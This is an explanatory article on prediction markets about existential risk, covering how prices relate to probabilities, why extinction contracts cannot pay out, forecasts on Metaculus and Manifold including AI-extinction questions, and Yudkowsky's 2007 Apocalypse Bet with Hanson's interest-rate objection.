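# Prediction markets on existential risk

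## How a prediction market produces a probability, and what extinction takes away

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. The contracts cover events such as elections, inflation figures, sport and the weather. Observers read the price as a probability, so a one-dollar contract that trades at 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. Economists and forecasters have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction, or of some smaller disaster, in a similar way. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to pay out the bets or spend the winnings.

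### Existential risk and the demand for a number

The usual definition of *existential risk* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which applies the term to any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Human extinction is the plainest case. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three others: humanity might survive without ever reaching technological maturity, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves treats extinction as catastrophic only if it comes early, since the species will die out some day whatever anyone does.

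A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors, who could still settle bets. Forecasters who need an exact threshold have to choose one. In the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

Nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from past cases, as insurers do with fires, because humanity has never gone extinct. Bostrom does argue that because people have survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, those hazards will probably not end the species in the next hundred. That reasoning doesn't help with dangers from new technology, which humanity has no record of surviving. Yet anyone who spends money on reducing such dangers has to choose among them, and *Collective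 Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) gives this need to set priorities as a main reason for the interest in estimates.

Extinction forecasts must therefore rely on judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ a lot. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a summary of the 2022 tournament, reports that the median specialist put extinction by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster (someone with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's view. For artificial intelligence alone, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence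 at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) puts the gap between superforecasters and specialists at roughly a factor of ten.

Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as *hazard rates*. A hazard rate is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant from 2022 to 2100, the specialists' 6% comes to about 0.08% a year and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.013%.

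A market would appeal here because it would let people who disagree by a factor of six bet on the difference. It would also give everyone else a single public number that anyone better informed could profit by correcting.

### A contract that pays one dollar

*Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2025) uses the example of whether the unemployment rate will exceed 5% in the fourth quarter. A YES contract pays one dollar if it does and nothing otherwise, while a NO contract pays one dollar if the rate stays at 5% or below.

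Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40% chance that unemployment will go above 5%, and Ben thinks the chance is 20%. Ana buys a YES contract from Ben for 30 cents, which amounts to Ben buying NO for 70 cents. The exchange holds the combined dollar until the statistics office publishes the figure. At *settlement*, the exchange decides whether the event happened and pays the winner. If unemployment went above 5%, Ana collects the dollar and gains 70 cents. Otherwise, Ben collects it and gains 30 cents. Both expected to gain 10 cents when they traded, because Ana valued her 40% chance of a dollar at 40 cents and Ben valued his 80% chance at 80 cents.

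The price moves because other people can join in. If a bad jobs report convinces some traders that the true chance is 45%, they will buy YES at 30 cents, then at 35, then at 40, and stop only when they no longer expect a profit. They can also take their gain early by selling before settlement. The argument for reading the price as a probability is that at any other price, someone who knows better could expect to profit by trading.

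The sums traded on prediction markets are no longer small. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyses 588 million trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026 on Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges of this kind.

### Why the price is not simply the average belief

When a contract trades at 30 cents, traders' average belief can be well above or below 30%. The economist Charles Manski shows this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), using a model in which traders care only about expected winnings and so put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Every dollar the exchange holds consists of 30 cents from a YES buyer and 70 cents from a NO buyer, so 30% of the money must be on YES. If budgets are unrelated to opinions, 30% of traders think the chance is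 above 30%, and 70% think it is below. The price therefore reflects the share of traders on each side of 30%, but not how far their beliefs are from it. For a price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², which at 30 cents is a range of 9% to 51%.

Few people bet everything they have, though, and the result changes once traders are cautious. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave their traders logarithmic utility, a standard assumption under which an extra dollar matters less the richer one is. A trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q then buys

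y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, and sells if the figure is negative. The stake now grows in proportion to the disagreement with the price. Purchases and sales must balance, and they do so only when p equals the average of all the q's, with each belief weighted by the wealth behind it. Under other common assumptions about risk, and with moderately scattered beliefs, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price usually stayed within about a percentage point of the average. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, had already traced Manski's puzzle to the same two ingredients, caution and the spread of opinion.

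This largely settles the matter for an election priced near 50 cents, but it is less reassuring for extinction. The gaps that Wolfers and Zitzewitz computed were largest for prices close to zero or one, and an error of one percentage point, which matters little at 50%, doubles an estimate of 1%. Manski's interval for a price of one cent runs from 0.01% to 1.99%. That is narrow in percentage points, but the upper end is about 200 times the lower, a difference that matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

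Bettors have long been known to overpay for unlikely outcomes, so a price of 3 cents may well overstate the chance. Data from actual trades don't show how large a correction to make, either. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, with a margin of error wide enough to include no loss. The loss was 6 cents per dollar when they counted every contract equally, but the same purchases gained 4 cents per dollar when they first grouped related contracts by event.

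The model of Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assumes that the event changes traders' wealth only through the bet. If that assumption fails, the price also reflects how much money is worth to traders in each outcome. Someone who expects to lose a job if unemployment rises might pay 35 cents for a contract with a 30% chance of paying a dollar, because the dollar would arrive when it is most needed. The extra 5 cents are an insurance premium. If a dollar would be less useful after the event, traders pay less than the probability. Ordinary frictions can also separate a price from a probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026), a study of markets on inflation figures, mentions trading fees, thin order books and stale quotes.

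### The cost of waiting

Ana's 30 cents and Ben's 70 stay with the exchange until settlement. The return they give up in the meantime is the *lock-up cost*. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract she believes is worth 60. She expects a 20% return whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, though, a bond paying 4% a year would return nearly 22% with much less risk, so she has a good reason not to trade on her information.

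The *real interest rate* is the yearly return on lending after inflation. A loan at 5% when prices rise by 3% has a real interest rate of about 2%, so someone who lends money instead of spending it can buy about 2% more a year later.

Polymarket's market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 shows how lock-up affects prices. For months, the NO contract traded at around 96 cents. Read as a probability, that price implied a 4% chance of the Second Coming. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) explains that a trader who put $1,000 into NO would earn about 4.2% for leaving the money there most of the year, roughly what a safe investment pays. Traders could therefore be practically certain of the outcome and still refuse to pay more. To account for this, the paper treats the price as the probability multiplied by a discount factor that generally gets smaller the further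 away settlement is. Correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of the apparent long-range mispricing in near-certain contracts.

Betting against an unlikely event also locks up more money per share than betting on it. When YES costs 3 cents, a buyer ties up 3 cents, while a skeptic who thinks the true chance is 1% must tie up 97 cents to earn 3. A low price can therefore stay too high, because traders who bet against it earn little on the money they tie up.

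Exchanges have responded by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, has done so since October 2024, and Polymarket has done so on selected markets since September 2025. Maresca tested the idea in simulated markets with language models as traders. In markets two years from settlement, interest raised the share of wealth that traders committed from 17% to 62% and restored about 83% of the accuracy lost to the long wait. That result is encouraging for two-year questions, but questions about extinction often run to 2100. Without such interest, a dollar certain to arrive at the end of 2100 is worth between 5 and 6 cents today, discounted at 4% a year.

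### What extinction takes away

A price can work as a probability only if someone can observe the outcome, the winner can use the payment, and the contract settles soon enough to make tying up the stake worthwhile. The unemployment contract meets all three conditions because an office publishes the figure, Ana can spend her dollar, and everyone knows the answer within months.

No one would be left to observe human extinction, so an exchange can settle a market on it only as NO, whether the true chance was one in ten or one in a million. Forecasters usually check a market by collecting all the events it priced at 10% and counting how many happened. Anyone who does this for extinction will count zero, so the check can't show whether the price was right.

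A YES buyer also has no way to profit, losing the stake if humanity survives and having no use for the dollar if it doesn't. Bostrom noted this problem in a footnote to his 2002 paper. He suggested that in other contexts market betting odds could serve as the best current estimate of a probability, but added that "only a fool would bet on human extinction". NO buyers can profit, because if they win they are alive to confirm the result and spend the money. With only one side able to profit, the price falls towards zero, whatever the traders believe.

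A contract on extinction by the end of next year settles soon enough, but the probability it is meant to measure is so small that fees and the cost of tying up money until settlement obscure it. A longer deadline raises the probability but also makes traders wait longer for the contract to settle.

Markets on other existential catastrophes fail for a different reason. People might still be alive, and an exchange might even be working, under a worldwide tyranny or after a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. But the definition requires the loss to be *permanent*, and no judge can establish that by a settlement date. Markets on global catastrophes are more workable. Survivors could tell that a tenth of humanity had died, though it is unclear what a dollar would then be worth to them, if banks and exchanges still functioned.

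### Markets, points, prizes and surveys

On *real-money markets* such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders risk their own funds. Yang and Sandberg observe that gambling laws, low participation and traders' impatience have limited these markets. *Play-money markets* such as Manifold use the same contracts but a currency that traders cannot spend elsewhere, so traders lose little by waiting for a contract to resolve but also gain less from being right.

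*Forecasting platforms that award points* involve no trading. On Metaculus, the best-known of them, each participant states a probability, the site combines the answers into a community forecast, and participants earn points for accuracy once the outcome is known. Its questions range from everyday events to existential risk. A *forecasting tournament* gathers participants for a set of questions and ranks them or pays prizes. Organisers can then give the best performers' answers more weight or put them in teams, methods that have outperformed individual experts on short- and medium-term questions. *Surveys* simply ask people for their forecasts. Manski preferred them to markets for some purposes, because a researcher can choose whom to question and see how much their answers vary, whereas a market includes only those who decide to trade.

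Points and prizes remove most of the lock-up cost, but they still depend on an outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy is so slow. Extinction questions have a worse flaw, because a participant who answers 0% will get a perfect score in every future where anyone survives to score the forecast. A plain survey avoids rewarding this false answer, but it also gives participants no reward for answering carefully.

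## Markets that ask directly whether humanity will go extinct

Suppose an exchange sells a contract that pays one dollar if humanity goes extinct by a given date. The amount a trader will pay for it depends on p, the probability they assign to extinction, and k, the *value after the event*, which is how much a dollar received after the catastrophe is worth to them compared with a dollar now. In an ordinary market k is 1, and for extinction it is 0. For disasters that leave survivors, k falls in between and can differ from one trader to the next. For example, an Australian commenting on *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on how extinction risk distorts betting, thought Australia's government was much more likely than most to keep functioning after a nuclear war. A payout after such a war would therefore be more useful there than elsewhere, but only if it came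 in Australian dollars.

### What each side of the bet is worth

Before interest is considered, a YES contract is worth pk to a trader who gives the catastrophe probability p, because it pays $1 only if the catastrophe happens, when a dollar is worth k. A NO contract pays $1 only if the catastrophe doesn't happen, so it is worth 1 − p. If YES trades at q, NO costs 1 − q. The trader therefore gains by buying YES when q is below pk and NO when q is above p. Between pk and p, the trader buys neither.

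In an ordinary market, the highest price at which a trader will buy and the lowest at which they will sell both equal the probability they assign to the event, so anyone who disagrees with the price has a reason to trade. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 40%, and would value a dollar half as much after it, has no reason to trade at any price from 20 to 40 cents. If the disaster is extinction, a dollar would be worth nothing to them afterward, and the range widens to 0 to 40 cents.

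In a hypothetical extinction market with three traders, Clara puts the chance of extinction at 1%, David at 10% and Elena at 40%, an average of 17%. If YES starts at 17 cents, NO costs 83 cents. Clara thinks NO is worth 99 cents and David thinks it is worth 90, so both buy it. David stops when YES falls to 10 cents. Elena thinks YES is far too cheap, but she would be dead when it paid out, so she gains nothing by holding it to the end. Clara keeps buying NO until YES costs about 1 cent.

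On an exchange that needs a YES buyer for every NO buyer, Clara might find nobody to trade with. Manifold avoids this by using a formula to sell both YES and NO and adjust the price after every purchase, so Clara could bring the price down alone. Ten more traders like Elena would make no difference, but one trader with enough money who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% would bring the price down to a tenth of a cent.

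The problem may be worse than that, because valuing NO at 1 − p assumes that Clara would otherwise have enjoyed her money before the end. If she would have left it in a savings account, extinction would make it worthless anyway, so she loses nothing by betting it. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* derives a general rule for this case. When extinction cancels a bet, a trader should value YES at the probability of the event *given that humanity survives*. For extinction itself that probability is zero, so NO is worth buying at any price below a dollar. The essay suggests that this is a large part of why neither Polymarket nor Kalshi seems to have a market on human extinction.

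The same rule slightly affects the prices of contracts on ordinary events that would change the risk of extinction. The essay's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would slow down AI by interrupting the supply of advanced chips. The essay assumes a 3% chance of extinction from AI during 2025, falling to 0.2% if China invades. A contract on the invasion that would otherwise be worth 9 cents is then worth 9.27 cents.

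### Lock-up holds the price up

Forgone interest can keep the price of YES above traders' estimates of the risk of extinction. Suppose a contract settles in ten years, and a trader who is 99% sure that NO will pay out could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth about 68 cents to her today, so, allowing for the 1% risk, she will pay at most about 67 cents for NO. She therefore has no reason to bet against YES until its price exceeds about 33 cents. That limit is about 5 cents for a contract that settles in one year and about 95 cents for one that settles in 2100.

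Real traders may want more than 4%. People who bet against the Second Coming in 2025 earned 5.5% in a market that attracted about $3.3 million, according to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026). Insiders call the contract the "Jesus bond", according to PBS's *What Prediction Markets Don't Want You to Know*. If Clara also wanted 5.5% a year, she would pay no more than 58 cents for NO in the ten-year extinction market, and YES could trade at 42 cents.

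The lack of any reward for YES pulls the price below what traders believe on average, while having money tied up until settlement lets the price stay above it. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. If settlement is ten years away and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, nobody who plans to hold a contract until settlement has a reason to trade at any price between 0 and 33 cents. The price within that range depends on where it started, on people who trade for fun or to make a point, and on people who hope to resell before settlement.

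### The questions on Metaculus and Manifold

No real-money market covers extinction, so the figures come from Metaculus and Manifold. In November 2017 a user called jzima posted *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* on Metaculus, where it will stay open until January 2100. A similar Manifold question asks about extinction before 2030 and resolves to NO if at least one human is alive on 1 January 2030. It uses Metaculus's definition of a human as someone descended from the people of around 2000 through live births, or able to have children with them. AIs and computer emulations of people don't count. Traders pointed out in the comments that if everyone alive had moved into a computer by then, the question would resolve to YES and the winners could still collect.

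Other questions concern AI alone. James Dillard's question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 is one of the larger of these on Manifold. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* counts from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.

| Question | Platform | Forecast or price | Participants | Date |
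|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction before 2100 | Metaculus | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | Metaculus | 33% | 413 | October 2025 |
| Extinction within 20 years, if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 | Metaculus | 22% | 44 | October 2025 |
| Human extinction five years after AGI | Metaculus | 1% | 70 | October 2024 |
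| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | 14% | 814 | June 2026 |

Forecasters disagree a lot, which a single figure does not show. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* had the same 1% median, with a range from 0.1% to 8%. On the question about AGI, the median was 1% but the mean was 13.2%. If the mean weights all forecasters equally, the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%.

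Some of these questions also measure less than their titles suggest. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders. A commenter, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to kill everyone, pointed out that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everybody. Traders are therefore betting on the narrower case in which AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold still settles its markets. The 5% figure leaves out the worst outcomes, so it is not the chance of a disaster of at least that size.

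### Forecasts that contradict each other

Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI, since the first includes the second. But a Manifold trader called jack noted that Manifold's price for extinction before 2030 was lower than its price for AI wiping out humanity before 2030. The gap between platforms is even wider, with Manifold at 14% for AI alone and Metaculus at 1% for all causes.

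Metaculus has had a similar problem, with a direct forecast of extinction well below what its related questions implied. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* compares the direct forecast, 0.3% by 2100, with the chance of a fall in population of more than 95% implied by a series of related questions. That chance was 12.16% based on the community's answers, and 3.66% when users with good records were given more weight. Using the table's 22% chance that such a fall leads to extinction, the implied chance of extinction would be 2.7% or 0.8%.

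Jack made the most detailed comparison, to defend the idea that AI might well kill everyone before 2030. He multiplied five Metaculus forecasts:

- 50% for a weak form of AGI by the start of 2027
- 48% for superintelligent AI within three years after that
- 50% for a bad transition to a world with such AI
- 75% that an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity kills at least 95%
- 40% that humanity dies out after a fall of 95%

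Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives 3.6% by the end of the decade, while the direct Metaculus forecast at the time was 1.4% for the whole period to 2100. Jack told readers not to take the 3.6% too seriously, but thought the true figure was higher because the steps are correlated. For example, if weak AGI arrives early, superintelligence probably will too.

jack's 3.6% may also be too high. Metaculus counted a transition as good only if "widely held moral ideals" ended up guiding the future, so a bad one could be a world in which nobody dies. The chain assumes that every bad transition leads to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If only one in four did, the product would be 0.9%. The last forecast also gives the survivors 20 years to die out, so part of the risk falls well after 2030. That forecast, Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population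 falling below 400 million*, had only 36 forecasters in December 2024, with a median of 30% and a range from 6.5% to 60%. By October 2025 the median was 22%, and using that figure instead would bring jack's estimate down to 2.0%.

A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* attributed such contradictions to different users answering different questions. On a real-money exchange where contracts resolve quickly, a trader could profit from two inconsistent contracts by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. Metaculus has no contracts to trade, and on Manifold the profit would depend on a YES contract that nobody can collect on.

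### Reading the price as a poll

In mid-2023, Manifold's market on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 stood at about 25%, although the model predicts that traders who cared only about winning would sell extinction contracts down towards zero or ignore them. *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement*, a post from Manifold's newsletter, used the market as an example, and a reader objected that buying YES could never make money. Manifold conceded that such markets are less reliable than others but held that the price was fairly representative of what users believed, because there was buying on both sides and, with play money, users can care more about finding the truth than about profit. It added that such a market "would obviously never work if real money was on the line".

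A price of 25% suggests that many people were stating an opinion, but the same post shows that Manifold's keenest traders care a good deal about play money. It describes a market on whether a well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May 2023. Several traders knew that one was coming. A few of them agreed not to push the price above 55% so that they could keep buying at a low price, and some posted jokes in the comments to make the rise look like a prank. Traders like these have no reason to buy YES in an extinction market except to resell it.

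Traders have little reason to buy NO either. Scrooge McDuck, who writes as a creator of markets on Manifold, says in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets there "trade more like opinion polls", partly because NO buyers can get better returns elsewhere on the site. This weakens one point in Manifold's reply, that the price seemed stable at 25% without large standing orders to hold it there. With six and a half years to wait, a trader like Clara who wanted 4% a year would not buy NO until YES passed 23 cents. If she wanted 5.5%, she would wait until it passed 30. The price could have been stable because correcting it offered too little return.

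Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists Manifold questions, including one on how AI would kill everyone. A commenter on it calls such markets "mana-weighted polls", mana being Manifold's currency. That seems the best description, but they differ from ordinary polls. Participants select themselves, they can vote again whenever someone else moves the price, and their votes count in proportion to the mana they commit. If humanity survives, YES voters lose the mana they spent to express their opinion, while NO voters get theirs back with a profit. One person can also have a large effect. Manifold's main worry about the 25% price was that a single user, Catnee, held so many of the YES contracts.

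Metaculus is closer to an ordinary poll, since users stake nothing. Its scoring still favours low answers about extinction, but the incentive to understate the risk is small. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction and answers honestly will lose 0.105 if humanity survives, compared with 0.010 for falsely answering 1%. The difference is less than a seventh of the 0.693 that an honest 50% forecast loses on any question, and the forecaster wouldn't benefit from it until 2100.

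The reward for careful thought is just as small and distant. However, the Metaculus median of 1% matches the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament. This suggests that the scoring has not lowered the Metaculus median far below what experienced forecasters believe, though it doesn't show that their belief is right.

### Selling before the end

If the price rises after alarming news, YES holders can sell and spend the gain before any extinction occurs. Finding a buyer is difficult because nobody profits by holding YES until the deadline.

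Traders who already hold NO are one source of demand for YES. Suppose YES stands at 1 cent and bad news raises Clara's estimate from 1% to 10%. Her NO contracts sell for 99 cents, but she now thinks they are worth 90, so she sells them. Selling NO has the same effect on the price as buying YES, and if the other NO holders think as she does, the price of YES will rise towards 10 cents. Elena can profit if she expected this and bought YES at 1 cent. Resale therefore lets the price reflect some information about danger. But Elena is betting on how worried people like Clara will become, and her own estimate of 40% matters only as a guide to that. Once the NO holders have sold, each buyer of YES depends on finding another buyer, and the last holder is left with a contract that can never be useful.

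NO holders also sell for reasons unrelated to the risk of extinction. A comment on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?*, an essay about the Polymarket contract on the Second Coming, gives an example. One trader buys YES for 3 cents, and another buys NO for 97. In November, the second trader sells NO for 95 cents to bet on New York's mayoral election, where a contract priced at 70 cents seems to be worth 85. YES now sells for 5 cents, so the first trader has gained 2 cents on a 3-cent purchase, even though nobody thinks the Second Coming has become more likely.

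Demand for cash can move prices by several percentage points. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* reports that as late as June 2024, Polymarket's price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, though the essay puts the real chance nearer 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep their money free for other bets. In a market on extinction, a price rise of that size would look like a sudden increase in danger.

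Pessimists profit from resale only if the price rises in time, whereas the optimist pays them at the start in the bets that economist Bryan Caplan describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

### Betting on later bets

Resale already rewards people for predicting what others will think, and a contract could do this directly. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Joshua Fox proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more. He calls the method "indirect and imperfect" but thinks it may be the best one available for extreme futures. For example, a contract could pay one cent in 2035 for every percentage point in that year's forecast of extinction by 2100. A trader who expects a forecast of about 6% would pay up to 6 cents, less interest. The wait is nine years instead of more than seventy, and money will probably still be worth something in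 2035.

However, the result can only be as good as the later forecast. If the 2035 figure is the price in an ordinary extinction market, and traders expect someone like Clara to have pushed it down to 1 cent, they will pay no more than 1 cent today. The bet also does not cover extinction before 2035.

On Manifold, Yudkowsky created a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but set it to cancel in 2027, so traders could gain only from changes in the price before then. Another user, Metastable, opened a market on whether the price of Yudkowsky's contract would be higher in the third quarter of 2026 than on 27 September 2023, when it was 21%. In June 2026 Metastable's market had 21 traders and a price of 12%. The traders evidently didn't expect the price of Yudkowsky's contract to rise above 21%, but it is unclear whether they thought AI had become safer or only that his market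 would attract fewer worried buyers.

A bet on a price also gives people a reason to move that price. In early February 2026, Polymarket opened a side market on whether the odds of Christ's return before 2027 would pass 5% on 17 February. According to Gizmodo's *Checking In on Polymarket*, this gave bettors in the side market a reason to buy YES in the original market, where the odds climbed to 4.7%. Edelstein (2026) found that people had traded about $22 million in the original market by 19 February, when YES stood at 4 cents. Many of Manifold's extinction markets would be much cheaper to move.

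One answer is to bet on people's opinions instead of on a price. The comments on Fox's post include such a plan for the question of which of two kinds of advanced AI will come first. In 2040, twenty people whose judgment the bettors already respect would be asked. Nobody could shift their answers by placing a few orders. A similar bet on extinction would still pay out based on what twenty people think in 2040, and it could pay out only if they were alive to answer.

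## The 2007 proposal for a market on the date of any apocalypse

In August 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky came across another poll on when the Singularity would occur, meaning the moment when AI far smarter than people transforms the world. He thought a prediction market might be slightly less worthless than a poll, but the events he had in mind, such as engineered plagues and runaway AI, would probably destroy the market too. *The Apocalypse Bet*, published on 9 August, suggested that people could bet on that destruction.

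### A payment that changes direction

In Yudkowsky's proposal, traders bet on whether trades will stop settling or the stakes will become worthless by some time T. Suppose Elena thinks gold will become worthless in April 2020, and Clara doesn't expect this until 2030. Clara pays Elena one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value then, Elena pays Clara two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030.

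If Elena is right, she receives ten ounces while she can still spend them and never returns any. If Clara is right, she pays out ten ounces and gets twenty back. If the end comes halfway through the second decade, Elena has returned ten ounces by then, so they break even in gold. The payments stop when an apocalypse happens, so nobody has to judge whether one has.

Unlike a YES buyer in an extinction market, Elena gets her winnings first. A reader of the post pointed out that the yearly instalments are unnecessary, because anyone certain that the world will end on 1 April 2020 should be willing to promise to pay any sum on 2 April in return for almost nothing today. In that simpler form, the bet is a loan in which Elena gets an ounce now and promises more than an ounce later.

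### From many loans to a date

Yudkowsky imagined a market in such contracts, with people who expect an early apocalypse collecting from people who expect a later one. He wrote that if the market's date stayed around 2080, he would take as much of that "free money" as he dared. He didn't explain how to calculate the date, but one way would be to let traders lend gold until various years and see how much they ask for in return.

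Suppose that in late 2026, for each ounce they lend, lenders want 1.2 ounces back in 2040, 1.55 ounces in 2060, or 2 ounces in 2080. If they care only about whether they will be repaid, the implied chance of repayment is one divided by the number of ounces promised, which gives 83%, 65% and 50%. The implied chance of an apocalypse by 2080 is therefore 50%, so 2080 is the market's median date.

This market is on the date of a *generic apocalypse*, which is any event, good or bad, after which nobody settles bets or the stakes are worthless. Yudkowsky's list of such events included "intelligence explosions of both Friendly and unFriendly type". In an intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves itself, and "Friendly" was his word for AI that is good for humanity. If a Friendly AI made everything people want practically free, repaying the debt would cost Elena nothing and do Clara no good. Elena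 gains as much from that future as from one in which everybody dies. A 50% chance of a generic apocalypse by 2080 could therefore be a 45% chance of paradise and a 5% chance of extinction, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky accepted this. He told a commenter that he wanted a date for a "meta-event" that included good outcomes, and he saw no way to distinguish between apocalypses except to ask participants why they had bet. He also wanted a clause cancelling the debt after a Friendly intelligence explosion, even if markets survived it. The clause could matter because, as Fox notes, some people might save to take their wealth into a transformed world where "old money" is still valuable. Without the clause, Elena would still owe Clara the gold in that world, despite having correctly predicted the transformation.

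### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, replied in the comments that bets like this "will just recover interest rates". An interest rate depends partly on how much people prefer to have things sooner, and partly on whether they think anyone will have to keep promises to pay later. Only the second part concerns an apocalypse, and Hanson thought the two were very hard to separate.

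At an interest rate of 1.3% a year, an ounce lent today grows to 1.2 ounces by 2040, 1.55 by 2060 and 2 by 2080. Lenders who were certain that the world would survive could therefore ask for the same repayments as in the lending example. The supposed date of the apocalypse is just the year in which a loan made today doubles, which would be 2050 at 3% interest and 2041 at 5%.

The same thing happens in the gold contract. Each ounce that Elena receives commits her to paying two ounces ten years later. Let r be the yearly rate at which she discounts future gold for reasons other than an apocalypse, and let s be the chance that the world lasts those ten years, so that she has to pay. The promise costs her 2s / (1 + r)¹⁰ ounces in today's terms. She breaks even when this equals the one ounce she receives, so

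s = (1 + r)¹⁰ / 2

The ten pairs of payments all give the same equation, so it holds for the whole contract. Elena gains by signing if she thinks the chance of survival is lower than s.

| Elena's discount rate | Survival chance at which she breaks even | Equivalent hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6.7% a year |
| 3% | 67% | 3.9% a year |
| 5% | 81% | 2.0% a year |
| about 7.2% | 100% | 0 |

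If we know only that Elena is just willing to sign, we can't tell which row she is in. She may think civilisation has an even chance of lasting another decade, or she may have no fears at all and discount the future by 7.2% a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, whereas models of whole economies typically use about 5%. At 33%, Elena would promise up to seventeen ounces in ten years for one ounce today, even if she were certain she would have to pay.

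Elena can also borrow elsewhere. If a bank will lend her gold at 5%, she will owe 1.63 ounces after ten years for each ounce she borrows, and an apocalypse would wipe out that debt too, so she has no reason to promise Clara two ounces. If Clara insists on two, other lenders who can otherwise earn only 5% will undercut her until the terms of the bet match the bank's. Even if Elena thinks the world will end next year, her opinion will barely affect the price unless people like her borrow enough to move interest rates in general.

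The break-even chance of survival also depends on what is staked. John_Maxwell, in *2007 Articles/Summaries*, restates the contract in dollars, which requires an interest rate that includes inflation. According to Kitco News' *Gold gains $54, silver jumps over 3% despite rising yields* (2026), the ten-year US Treasury bond yielded about 5.06% on 2 December. At that rate, a promise of two dollars for one breaks even at a survival chance of 82%. American consumers expected long-run inflation of 3.2%, so the real interest rate was roughly 1.9%. A stake that kept pace with inflation would break even at 60%. Neither figure isolates the risk of an apocalypse, because the Treasury yield already includes any allowance bond buyers make for one.

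### Other ways to escape the debt

A commenter called Sebastian described an old hedonist who expects to die within a few years and doesn't care what happens to his heirs. He could take Clara's gold, spend it and "default on his debt by dying". The effect could be large. *The implied longevity curve* (Milevsky, Salisbury and Chigodaev, 2018) estimated survival chances from the prices of life annuities, which pay a regular income until the buyer dies. Prices in 2013 implied that a 75-year-old man who bought one had a 46.1% chance of reaching 90. A selfish man with those chances could promise 2.2 ounces in fifteen years for one ounce today and break even on average, even if the interest rate were zero and nobody else were in danger.

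Yudkowsky replied that the contract would have to bind the bettor's estate or descendants. As an example, he imagined a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who had said that AI was more than 100 years away. One man's estate would eventually pay the other's.

Binding the estate would help Clara collect, but it wouldn't change the mind of a man who doesn't care about his heirs. In a model by Growiec and Prettner, a selfish person's discount rate is roughly the yearly risk of their own death plus the yearly risk of human extinction. If people value their descendants' consumption as much as their own and each generation replaces the last, extinction is the only reason left in the model to discount the future. Yudkowsky's clause would therefore give a price less distorted by traders' own risk of death if the traders cared about their descendants than if they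 were selfish.

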